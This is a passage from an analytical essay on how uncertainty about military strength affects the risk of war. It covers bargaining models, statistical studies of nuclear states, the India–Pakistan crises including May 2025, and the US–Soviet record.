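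Now suppose that B does not know its own strength either. Both sides put B's chance of winning at 0.55, A offers 0.45, and B accepts. A knows no more than before, but there is no war because B has no private information that would lead it to refuse. In this model, the risk of war is lower when neither side knows how well an untried weapon works than when only its owner knows.

Fey and Ramsay answer that A learns from B's refusal and would then improve its offer if the rules of the game allowed it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with more than two levels of strength, A can stay hopeful after a refusal. They add that if A could always reopen talks and so prevent a war, it would never need to concede anything. Their best point is that a threat is much poorer evidence of strength than Alice's agreement to play, because a weak state may well threaten war in the hope of a better deal, while Alice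 would never agree to play with a 1. Fearon reports that Germany's foreign secretary dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914, predicting "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, later let either side start a war alone. One example is an unproven technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. A country that can attack with gas wins 90% of the time against one that can do neither, but only 30% against one that can only defend. All other pairings are even, and peace gives each side half the prize.

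A country with only defences does not attack, even when the losses from war are small enough that its 57% average chance of winning makes war look better than peace. Its decision matters only if the rival is not attacking anyway, and such a rival has no gas to defend against, so the country would have only even odds of winning and would still suffer the losses of war. Two such countries therefore stay at peace. In a second example, every type of country expects to do worse by fighting than by settling, yet two countries may still fight because each attacks in case the other is the vulnerable type. Both results require that the terms of peace are fixed, so that neither side can offer the other concessions to prevent an attack.

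### Different priors

These models assume that both sides start with the same prior. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, instead model two nations that start with different beliefs about which of them would eventually win, and that bargain while they fight. In their model, a later dispute is less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one.

Smith and Stam gave the example of two countries that watch a new weapon used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that a shared prior can produce the same disagreement. In their example, A would beat B in two of six equally likely cases. A's private information narrows the six to two, one of which A would win. B's narrows them to three, of which A would win only that same one. A therefore puts its chance of winning at one half,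 and B puts A's chance at one third. Both then learn that the losing case A still considered possible, which was also among B's three, is false. A's estimate rises to 1 and B's only to one half, so the same news widens their disagreement.

Fey and Ramsay also ask what a different prior could be, since education, culture and experience are all kinds of information. They argue that saying states fight because their priors differ explains no more than saying they fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might settle.

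The two accounts differ over what disclosure can achieve. In Fey and Ramsay's example, A and B could reach the same estimate by sharing their information, but governments with different priors could not, unless they had a long shared record to learn from. An untested weapon has no such record, so different priors are easiest to defend in that case.

Disclosure can even remove a deal that existed before. Suppose A's government judges its new missile using the neutral analyst's Beta(1,1) prior from the last section, while B's government uses the sceptic's Beta(1,9). A will win with probability 0.75 if the missile works and 0.30 if it fails, and fighting again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Before any tests, the two estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 0.18, which is less than the combined reduction of 0.2, so a deal exists. A then shows B two successful tests. The gap grows to about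 0.23, and the deal disappears. The gap falls to about 0.17 after ten successes, which makes a deal possible again, and to 0.03 after a hundred.

Fey and Ramsay concede in their 2007 paper that different priors may lead to war. They also prove that any model with different priors is equivalent to one in which the sides share a prior but process information badly. A historian who sees two governments interpret the same trials differently therefore cannot tell from their choices alone whether they had different priors or processed the results badly.

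### Ambiguity on purpose

States sometimes deliberately create doubt about their strength. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a big one. If the big power cannot tell whether the weapons exist, the small power gets some of their deterrent value without building them. Ambiguity therefore reduces the incentive to arm. But in the model it also leaves the big power with less information, which can lead to harmful mistakes, and it does not always protect the small power from attack. These results depend on the small power knowing whether it has the weapons when the big power does not.

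*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would strike pre-emptively if it looked strong. Staying vague about its strength can be the country's best policy, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq before 2003 resembles this case. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about the American response when he refused inspectors.

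Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask why rivals have military secrets. In their model, two states, A and B, arm in secret and then bargain. If B expected A to buy a certain number of missiles and settle peacefully, A could secretly buy fewer, save the money and get the same settlement. But if B expected A to be unarmed, B could arm and attack. Each state therefore has reason to be unpredictable, and the resulting uncertainty sometimes leads to war. The result depends on arms being costly and hidden.

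Fearon notes that a rising state may seek out a war to prove its strength, because rivals discount mere claims. An army that has never fought, or that has a weapon nobody has seen work, would have the most to gain from proving itself this way. It would also take the greatest risk if its own commanders do not know how the weapon will perform.

### When the uncertainty resolves

War can also follow from uncertainty that involves no secrets. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources. After the offer, chance makes the rebels stronger or weaker. Both sides see the change, and either can then fight, but they cannot renegotiate. Taylor measures uncertainty by the range of possible changes.

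When the range is narrow, the government makes an offer generous enough to keep the peace whatever happens. War destroys resources, and the government can keep some of what it saves by preventing it. As the range widens, the government has to offer more, because the rebels might become stronger. Past a certain point, it would have to give up more to guarantee peace than it expects to lose by risking war. It then cuts its offer and gambles that the rebels will turn out too weak to fight. Beyond that point, more uncertainty means smaller offers and a higher chance of war. If the range is wide enough, no offer can guarantee peace.

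This looks like the opposite of the earlier case, in which a range of 0.3 to 0.7 made a deal easier, but the difference is mostly in the timing. In that case, the planners had to choose between peace and war without learning the true odds. Suppose instead that they agree on a split, then learn A's true chance of winning, and only then decide whether to fight. If the chance is 0.7, A will fight unless its share is at least 0.6. If the chance is 0.3, B will fight unless A's share is at most 0.4. No split meets both conditions, so no agreement made beforehand is safe. By this reasoning, a public weapon test soon after a treaty could be more dangerous than no test.

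Taylor's result also depends on the ban on renegotiation. Once both sides have seen the change, they agree about the odds, and a new bargain would leave both better off than war. Taylor defends the ban for countries where violence is the only way to reopen a settlement, and where peace talks are hard to arrange. The ban is less realistic for two governments in regular contact, unless events move too fast for their diplomats.

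Even a correct model of this kind might not predict particular wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that explaining why one crisis and not another becomes a war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Two governments can allow in their bargain for a danger they both see, so the final cause of war tends to be something at least one of them could not see. An outside observer usually cannot see it either. Researchers can still study whether wars are more or less common on average when their outcomes are harder to predict, as Bas and Schub did.

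## Statistical studies: uncertainty, inexperience and conflict between states

In theory, doubt about who would win a war can either prevent it or cause it. Political scientists have used records of past disputes to find out which happens more often. Those records cover many ordinary conflicts between states but very few cases involving nuclear weapons.

### Doubt about who will join a war

Researchers had usually judged how uncertain a war would be from the balance of power between the two sides, or from the number of great powers in the world. Bas and Schub object that these measures ignore who else might join in. Suppose A has 6 units of military strength and B has 4. If the only other state, C, has 1 unit, A's side is stronger whichever state C joins. If C has 5, the side it joins is stronger, even though the balance between A and B is the same. The number of great powers doesn't show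 how uncertain a war would be either, since three great powers may be nearly equal or very unequal.

Their own measure works for any number of states and gives more weight to the stronger ones. It is highest when many states have roughly equal strength. They compared it with the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, a standard list of cases where one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and adjusted for distance, regime type, alliances and existing rivalries.

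Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty, with other factors held constant, lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%, a drop of about 38%. The expected number of new conflicts a year fell from about 11 to less than 1, a drop of more than 90%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The yearly count is probably the weaker evidence, because the world's distribution of military strength changes slowly and many other things changed over the same decades. When Bas and Schub counted mainly states in the same region, the expected number of conflicts fell to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict was not statistically significant in some models.

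These results support the view that states are, on average, prudent about at least one kind of uncertainty. The measure reflects doubt about which side other states will take, assuming that governments can roughly estimate each state's strength. It does not rise when a state deploys an untried weapon. It also cannot fully separate fear of the unknown from fear of a large war, since a conflict that several strong states might join would be destructive even if everyone knew who would win.

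In another paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Bas and Schub studied the uncertainty that arises when one side knows something the other doesn't. They used secret alliances, which historians now know about but opponents at the time did not. Conflict was more likely when a state's secret allies were more numerous or powerful than its opponents expected. Together, the two papers fit the bargaining models in which conflict is more likely when one side has hidden strength than when both sides share the same uncertainty.

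### Certainty in American crisis records

Those studies derive their measure of uncertainty from the distribution of power, so it cannot show how sure any leader felt. Schub studied leaders' uncertainty on 44 occasions when the United States could have used force, from the Eisenhower administration to the Ford administration. He measured how often presidents and their advisers used words from a dictionary of terms that express uncertainty, in about 850 declassified texts.

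Schub found that the effect of certainty on conflict depends on its source. Greater certainty was associated with less conflict when the State Department was heavily involved, but with more conflict when presidents sidelined its diplomats. A president's combat experience made a similar difference. Schub argues that combat teaches leaders to distrust their first estimates, so leaders without combat experience are more prone to overprecision.

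Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but 44 cases are few for a model that also adjusts for the president's age and party, the type of enemy and several other factors. The result about combat is especially fragile, because only five presidents held office in those years. Schub still lists the paper as a working paper. A president who has already decided to fight might also leave the diplomats out, so their absence could be a result of the decision rather than a cause.

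Schub's dissertation, *Certainty and War* (2016), addresses another worry, that overprecision is obvious only in hindsight. Kennedy relied on confident CIA estimates about a popular uprising in Cuba before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, as Bush did on confident Pentagon estimates about stability after Saddam Hussein before the Iraq War of 2003. In both cases, the advisers the president had sidelined expressed more doubt before the fighting began. The book *Wars of Ignorance* (2025) develops the argument that leaders' misplaced certainty comes from silencing diplomats.

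The evidence about advisers is stronger than the evidence about war. Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) analysed 5,404 statements from 61 American crises. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6% of what State Department officials told presidents and 5.0% of what other advisers told them, a relative difference of 12%, plus or minus 11 points. This was partly because State Department officials talked more about an enemy's politics, which is usually harder to assess than its forces. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain.

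Diplomats were not much more dovish than defense officials. The State and Defense Departments took much the same position in nearly half of the crises, while Defense was more aggressive in 30% and State in 25%. A president who excludes diplomats therefore mainly loses their knowledge of which things are unknown.

Schub notes that the usual pattern could reverse when an enemy is secretive and its commanders are untested. The same might be true of an untested weapon. Its size and numbers may be easy to observe while its performance is not, and military advisers used to assessing familiar forces could carry over certainty that the new case does not justify. More generally, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that overprecision was common among officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners.

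### New arsenals and old ones

When a state has just built nuclear weapons, neither it nor its rivals have experience of how the weapons will affect its disputes. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, asked whether behaviour changes as that experience accumulates. He studied reciprocation, in which a state answers a military challenge with a threat or force of its own.

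New nuclear states were more likely to reciprocate challenges, and other states were more likely to reciprocate theirs. Both effects reversed as states had nuclear weapons for longer. The effects were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance does not measure their size. The early pattern looks more like each side testing what the new weapons are worth than like governments automatically holding back when they face an unfamiliar danger.

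A state can reciprocate only a challenge it has received, so the later pattern depends on which challenges states choose to make. An experienced nuclear power might meet less resistance because its rivals have grown cautious, or because it has learned to challenge them only where they will give way.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) doubt that nuclear weapons have had much measurable effect on war. Earlier work had suggested that nuclear dyads, pairs of rivals that both have nuclear weapons, were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller used methods they consider more appropriate and found no significant difference in either wars or lower-level conflict.

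A small sample can produce such an enormous ratio. Suppose, for example, that ordinary pairs of states fight one war per 1,000 years, and that nuclear dyads together have gone 500 years without one. Even at the ordinary rate, they would have a 61% chance of avoiding war for that long. But the best-fitting estimate of their war rate is zero, which makes them infinitely safer, and statistical software may approximate infinity with a very large number. A single war would raise the estimate to twice the ordinary rate. In the real data, the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 could count as such a war, depending on whether it passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

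The same scarcity limits Bell and Miller's result, because failing to find a significant effect in so few cases does not show that no effect exists. An average over all the years of possession could also hide the pattern Horowitz reports, if more conflict in the early years offsets less conflict later.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think this is because nuclear states take on wider interests. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed the data and found that this result depended on including every pair of states and treating them as comparable. Without those assumptions, the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners was much less robust, and nuclear states were less likely to be targets in military disputes. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found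 that opponents of nuclear states used violence with more restraint in the crises of 1945 to 2000, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Some conflict may have shifted into forms that the usual data don't record. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that nuclear dyads were significantly more likely to engage in it. A government that cautiously avoids a direct clash with a nuclear rival by arming the rival's enemies may still be creating another danger.

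### Learning from fear

Horowitz's result shows a change over time but not what leaders learned. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that they learned from being frightened. On this account, leaders who want to change the status quo expect nuclear weapons to help them, so they push too hard and cause a crisis. If they then fear that nuclear war is hours or days away, they become much less willing to take risks, an effect that reading about nuclear danger does not have.

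Cohen's main cases are Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Mao after the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and Pakistan's Musharraf after the crisis with India in 2002. Khrushchev's frightening moment came about three years after the Soviet Union became able to reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles, Mao's came five years after China's first nuclear test, and Musharraf's came twelve years after Pakistan developed nuclear weapons. Khrushchev later said "it would have been insane not to have been scared." He made no further attempt to put missiles in Cuba and accepted a situation in West Berlin that he had called intolerable.

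Cohen rejects the idea that the weapons themselves made leaders cautious, since the weapons were there both before and after the change. He also doubts that stronger defences explain the change, because no defence could have prevented Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum over Berlin. The different delays before leaders became cautious support his case a little, since the delays should have been more similar if only years of possession mattered.

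But three cases cannot establish the mechanism, and fear is hard to measure from speeches and memoirs. Starting from a country's worst crisis also biases the comparison, because whatever comes next will usually be calmer even if nobody has learned anything. A better test would include leaders who went through an equally dangerous crisis without becoming afraid, but Cohen has few such cases. And leaders can learn from fear only if their crises end without nuclear war.

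### Ten states and no nuclear war

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which gave them up. Listing every pair of states in every year can produce a dataset with thousands of rows, but not thousands of independent observations. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins et al., shows the same problem on a smaller scale in a dataset of nuclear crises compiled by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, which includes each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. If one side wins, the other loses, so the second row adds little information, and a model that treats the rows as independent will understate the uncertainty in its results.

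States also do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) links nuclear proliferation to leaders' backgrounds, particularly whether they had been rebels. If the leaders who seek the bomb are also readier to take risks abroad, a study could wrongly attribute to the weapon disputes they would have started anyway. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) reports that a state's risk of being attacked rose as it came closer to having nuclear weapons, then fell dramatically once it had them, though not below the risk for states that had never sought them. So the bomb looks protective when compared with the year before a state acquired it, but not when compared with states that never tried.

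Time causes a similar difficulty. As an arsenal ages, rival governments also settle borders, set up hotlines and replace their leaders. Within one country, the age of the arsenal and the calendar year rise together. Only comparisons between countries can separate them, and there are just ten countries to compare. Unsurprisingly, *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin, 2019) describes nuclear scholars as still deeply divided over methods as well as answers.

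The data lack the most important outcome, nuclear war, which has not occurred in the roughly 77 years since a second state tested a nuclear weapon in 1949. The rule of three, which bounds a failure rate when no failures have been observed, gives a 95% upper limit of just under 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in fifty years would be about 86%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule this one out. The calculation also assumes that the danger has been constant, which it surely has not.

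### From the average to the extreme case

The average prudence of governments is evidence against the claim that they generally respond to doubt by attacking. A planner without better information can reasonably use it as a starting point for forecasting an unprecedented crisis. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of catastrophe, which may depend on a few unusual leaders.

Suppose a crisis normally carries a 1% chance of war, and greater uncertainty cuts this to 0.5% for 99 leaders in 100 but raises it to 30% for the other one. The average chance falls to about 0.8%, so a statistical study would correctly find that uncertainty makes war less likely. Yet that one leader would account for more than a third of the remaining risk. Schub's work suggests that such leaders might be those who are more certain than their evidence justifies and have nobody to tell them so.

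Cohen's psychological argument implies another exception. Fear makes people more cautious when they think they have some control over the danger, but has little effect when they think they have none. A leader who believes nuclear war can still be avoided may back down, but one who believes it is coming anyway has much less reason to. The three leaders in Cohen's cases all thought they had some control.

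*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Under those conditions, the rivals with the fewest conventional wars could be the closest to nuclear war, and a study that counted only conventional wars would rate them the safest.

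## Case studies: how new nuclear rivals behaved

Statistics on ten nuclear states can show how their disputes went on average, but not what leaders expected of a new weapon or how they judged a rival's weapon. Historians can partly establish this for India and Pakistan, which were hostile neighbours before either had a bomb. Each had about 170 nuclear warheads in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*.

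### Weapons that nobody had proved

India exploded its first nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The device weighed 1,400 kg, and its designers had trouble with the part that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda find little sign that India presented itself as a nuclear power after the test. It had little plutonium for more bombs, deployed none and did not test again for 24 years.

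Pakistan's leaders took India's 1974 nuclear test as a military threat, having lost the country's eastern half in a war with India three years earlier. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, wrote to assure Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, her Pakistani counterpart, that the purpose was peaceful. Bhutto replied that "it is a question not only of intentions but of capabilities." Pakistan sped up its own bomb programme, and the engineer A. Q. Khan left his work on uranium enrichment in Europe to join it.

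Pakistan built nuclear weapons without exploding one. China had supplied a design it had tested in 1966, and between 1983 and 1995 Pakistan carried out 24 "cold tests" of compact devices. In a cold test, engineers set off the bomb's conventional explosives around a core without enriched uranium and check for neutrons. Samar Mubarakmand, a physicist in the programme, said detecting neutrons made him "more than 100% sure" that the same bomb with enriched uranium would produce fission.

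That was a confident extrapolation, though Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests showed it was right about fission. But a cold test cannot measure the force of a nuclear explosion or show whether an aircraft can deliver the bomb. Feroz Khan, a historian of the programme, concludes from Mubarakmand's account that people inside it still doubted in 1990 whether they could deliver the devices "with any degree of assurance".

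Pakistan's leaders apparently used the weapon to send signals anyway. During an uprising in Kashmir in 1990, they feared that India would attack their main enrichment plant. General Mirza Aslam Beg, then the army chief, later described steps that hinted at the dispersal of nuclear weapons, "not to precipitate a crisis but to deter". He wanted the Americans to notice as much as he wanted the Indians to. Other prominent officials, including the foreign minister at the time, dispute parts of the story.

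### Whether an unproven weapon deters

A bomb need not be reliable to deter a major attack. Suppose a government would gain 5 from an invasion but lose 100 if a nuclear bomb hit one of its cities. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is above 5%. If it is sure the victim would use its bomb, a bomb that works half the time deters it as well as a perfect one. But if it is planning a small border raid with the same gain, and thinks there is only a 2% chance of a nuclear response, even a perfect bomb would not deter it.

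The record of other doubtful weapons fits the first half of this reasoning. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, probably yielded less than two kilotons, which showed that the country wanted a bomb but did not yet have a good one. Nobody attacked it, and Lewis and Panda suggest that American officials already treated it as a nuclear power. In 2002 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had asked on television what it would do "with another two or three nuclear weapons". But by 2006 the United States was also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and South Korea's president strongly preferred diplomacy, so the bomb may have made little difference.

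An unproven weapon has less effect on a rival that does not believe in it. India seems to have underrated Pakistan's progress during the Brasstacks crisis of 1986–87, when Pakistan feared a pre-emptive strike. After India's tests in May 1998, its home minister, L. K. Advani, told Pakistan to "roll back its anti-India policy", as though only India had the bomb. Pakistan held its own tests later that month.

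India's leaders were equally untroubled by doubts about their own weapons. One of the devices India exploded in 1998 was a hydrogen bomb whose second stage failed, as the test site's director disclosed in 2009. The government acknowledged no major weakness in its deterrent. Lewis and Panda conclude that new nuclear states decide how much nuclear capability is enough mainly on political grounds and treat reliability as a detail. Such confidence could be justified if rivals are as easily deterred as the arithmetic suggests, but the leaders had no way to check whether they were.

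### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

After the nuclear tests, many leaders and analysts in India and Pakistan assumed that small arsenals would be enough, according to *No Surprise* in The National Interest. Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee said in 1999 that the nuclear weapon "helps in preserving the peace". That February, the two governments signed the Lahore Declaration, which promised talks on nuclear doctrine and measures against accidents.

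Fighting broke out a few months later, after Pakistani soldiers seized positions at Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Pakistan's government passed the soldiers off as insurgents. Bell and Miller (2022) cite several scholars who think that Pakistan expected fear of nuclear war to slow India's response. A later study gives nuclear weapons a smaller role. India recovered the ground without crossing the Line of Control, and Pakistan had to withdraw.

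The two governments drew different lessons. India concluded that it could fight and win a limited war against a nuclear rival. Pakistan did not conclude that its nuclear shield had failed, and it publicised arrangements that would make nuclear weapons available to its commanders in a crisis. Its civilian government held no inquiry into the operation, largely because it feared the army's opposition.

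Five more crises followed, and India's use of force has grown since 2016.

| Crisis | What set it off | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops seized positions at Kargil | Fought on its own side of the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Mobilised its army but did not attack |
| 2008 | Gunmen killed about 166 people in Mumbai | None |
| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Raided across the Line of Control |
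| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitary troops at Pulwama | Bombed undisputed Pakistani territory |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam | Struck targets across Pakistan with missiles and drones |

India's early restraint looks like caution about an unknown danger. Senior Indian officials have said that the prospect that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons deterred them after the Mumbai attack. But each unpunished attack also gave India a reason to look for ways to use force without setting off a nuclear war. The 2019 air strike was the first time any nuclear power had bombed another's undisputed territory. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that the air force had called Pakistan's bluff.

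Bell and Miller count the Mumbai attack, which they say Pakistan backed, as evidence that Pakistan had not learned restraint. Cohen had argued that Pervez Musharraf learned to take fewer risks from the fear of war in 2002. The two views are compatible because Musharraf had left office three months before the attack. If individual leaders learn restraint from their own fear of war, their successors may have to learn it again.

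### Four days in May 2025

India blamed Pakistan for the killings at Pahalgam on 22 April 2025. Pakistan denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which had survived every earlier crisis, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

*Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary's report for the Stimson Center, reconstructs the fighting that followed. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, including two in Pakistan's Punjabi heartland, its deepest strikes there since 1971. India avoided military targets and says it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop there if Pakistan did not escalate. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Clary thinks the crisis could have ended then, because each side had shown it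 could hurt the other.

That night, according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places. Pakistan publicly denied it. In the morning India attacked air defence sites, including a radar in Lahore, and described this as a response of the same kind and intensity. But Pakistanis' own government had told them there had been no Pakistani attack, so they saw India's strikes as new aggression. The two sides seem to have repeated the exchange the next night.

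On 9 May American officials received intelligence that alarmed them. Clary thought it might concern Pakistani missiles or nuclear readiness. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites a later press report that it concerned an Indian cruise missile. At about 9:30 p.m. Indian time, Vice President JD Vance called Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation.

Within hours, India struck at least eleven sites, most of them air bases, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. It is still unclear which side escalated first. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that India's strike on the Nur Khan air base near the capital "left us with no option but to retaliate". But Indian press reports say India intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile shortly after midnight, at least two hours before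 that strike.

On the morning of 10 May, news outlets reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied this a few hours later. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to both governments. Pakistan's director of military operations tried to phone his Indian counterpart at about 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but the Indian officer was reportedly in a meeting. They spoke in the early afternoon, and in a second call agreed to a ceasefire from 5 p.m. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

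### Two opposite lessons

Modi announced on 12 May that India would answer any terrorist attack with force and would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", a policy the Indian government presented as a "new normal". Four days later Pakistan's foreign ministry denied that any such new normal existed and said that the country's counterstrikes had made its deterrent more credible. On India's account, the crisis showed that nuclear powers have room to fight a conventional war, while Pakistan claimed to have eliminated that room.

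McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and officers from the two countries. One called the mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages both sides to accept more risk next time. McClafferty concludes that both governments believed they could control escalation. The interviewees spoke after the crisis had ended safely, which may have made it look more controllable than it had felt. South Asian Voices (2025) also reports that both countries believe their crises will not become nuclear.

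President Trump, by contrast, said in early 2026 that the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" without American efforts. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) says this claim has some truth in it. India denies that it needed a mediator. Nobody can rerun the crisis without the American telephone calls, so the evidence cannot settle how much they mattered.

### The United States and the Soviet Union up to Cuba

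The superpowers also had their most dangerous crisis while their arsenals were fairly new. Clary, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, works out when each nuclear state first fielded weapons likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles in underground silos or on submarines. The United States did so in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1963. By this measure, the Soviet Union did not yet have a survivable force in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed its missiles in Cuba.

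Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. Cohen credits fear with Khrushchev's later restraint, but Bell and Miller suggest that the two sides had settled the political disputes behind the early crises. They add that tension rose again in the 1980s as that settlement broke down. The renewed tension is easier to explain by politics than by learning, unless governments can also forget what they learned from earlier crises.

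A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) cautions against applying theories built on the US-Soviet rivalry to rivals with unequal arsenals and different doctrines. Washington is about 8,000 km from Moscow, while India and Pakistan share a border, so Indian and Pakistani leaders would have much less time to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

### The argument over nuclear learning

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, looked for learning in five areas of the superpowers' relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of control, the spread of weapons to other states, the stability of the arms race and the structure of forces. The degree of learning differed between areas, and there was little in the last two. Later writers argued more generally that new nuclear states come to see the weapons as useful for deterrence and not much else. Horowitz's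 estimates, in which nuclear states behave differently as they gain experience, lend this argument some support.

Bell and Miller object that governments learn badly about a subject they keep secret. Pakistan's programme was so closed that even its military and civilian institutions hardly discussed doctrine. The lessons are also ambiguous, because nuclear weapons usually stay in the background of a crisis. Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs caused Japan's surrender in 1945, the only time anyone has used them in war.

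A state may also learn that aggression works. Bell and Miller think Pakistan learned that its weapons limit India's ability to retaliate, and that India became less restrained as a result. India's arsenal was at first small, stored in separate pieces under civilian control and suited only to retaliation. India has since made part of the arsenal ready for faster use, improved the accuracy of its missiles and shown interest in being able to destroy Pakistan's weapons in a first strike. Pakistan is probably not the only cause, since Lewis and Panda attribute many of India's new weapons to its rivalry with China.

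The best evidence for learning is the fall in accidents. By the count that Bell and Miller cite, the United States had 19 accidents involving nuclear weapons in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and only one between 1970 and 1980. If accidents had continued at the 1960s rate, the chance of having at most one in a decade would have been below 1 in 10,000, so luck is a poor explanation. Changes in reporting could account for some of the fall, but one known cause is that in 1968, after a string of accidents, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, a practice it had begun in 1958.

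False alarms remained a danger. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. The president's national security adviser was minutes from waking him when officers found the mistake. In 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty ignored his instructions to pass on the warning. Arms control is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the superpowers had no shared idea of stability, and that each used its own version to advance its own agenda in the talks.

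The pattern suggests that states learn most where they get frequent feedback. The American military had 31 accidents to study over twenty years, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Leaders have faced only a handful of nuclear crises, each with different people and weapons.

### Skill or luck

Either skill or luck could explain why a crisis ended without nuclear war. Suppose one theory is that India and Pakistan manage their crises well, and each crisis has a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. Another is that they have been lucky, and the chance is 20%. Someone who initially considers the theories equally likely should give the first a probability of 55% after one crisis without nuclear war and 78% after six. If the chance under the second theory is only 5%, six such crises raise the probability of the first theory to just 56%.

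The actual evidence is even weaker, because the six crises happened under different conditions. India went further in 2025 than in 2019, so the safe outcome in 2019 was a poor guide to how the 2025 crisis would end. Narang and Sagan attribute the avoidance of escalation so far largely to luck, but the outcomes alone cannot establish that either.

How leaders behaved during a crisis is better evidence than how it ended. In the 2025 crisis, India and Pakistan both showed some skill. Neither is known to have sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and they made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. But each was sometimes surprised by the other's moves, and probably mistook some replies for escalation when the other meant them as proportionate. India struck the Nur Khan air base, which is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations.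 India knew this, but Clary found too little evidence to say whether Pakistan understood the strike as India meant it.

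## Historical cases: forecasts made before wars of a new kind

Before 1914, in the 1930s and before 1973, planners studied a few earlier wars and applied the lessons to new weapons or much larger armies. Each time, a war followed, so historians can compare the forecasts with what happened. They cannot do this for forecasts of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

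### What European armies learned from 1870 and 1904–05

In 1870 Prussia and its German allies trapped a French army at Sedan and captured the emperor, Napoleon III, within seven weeks of the war's start. But France raised new armies, irregulars attacked German troops, and the fighting went on for months. According to the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning* (2008), the German public remembered Sedan and celebrated it every year. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff who had won the war, instead concluded from it that defeating an army was no longer enough to defeat a nation. He warned that a general European war might last seven years or even thirty.

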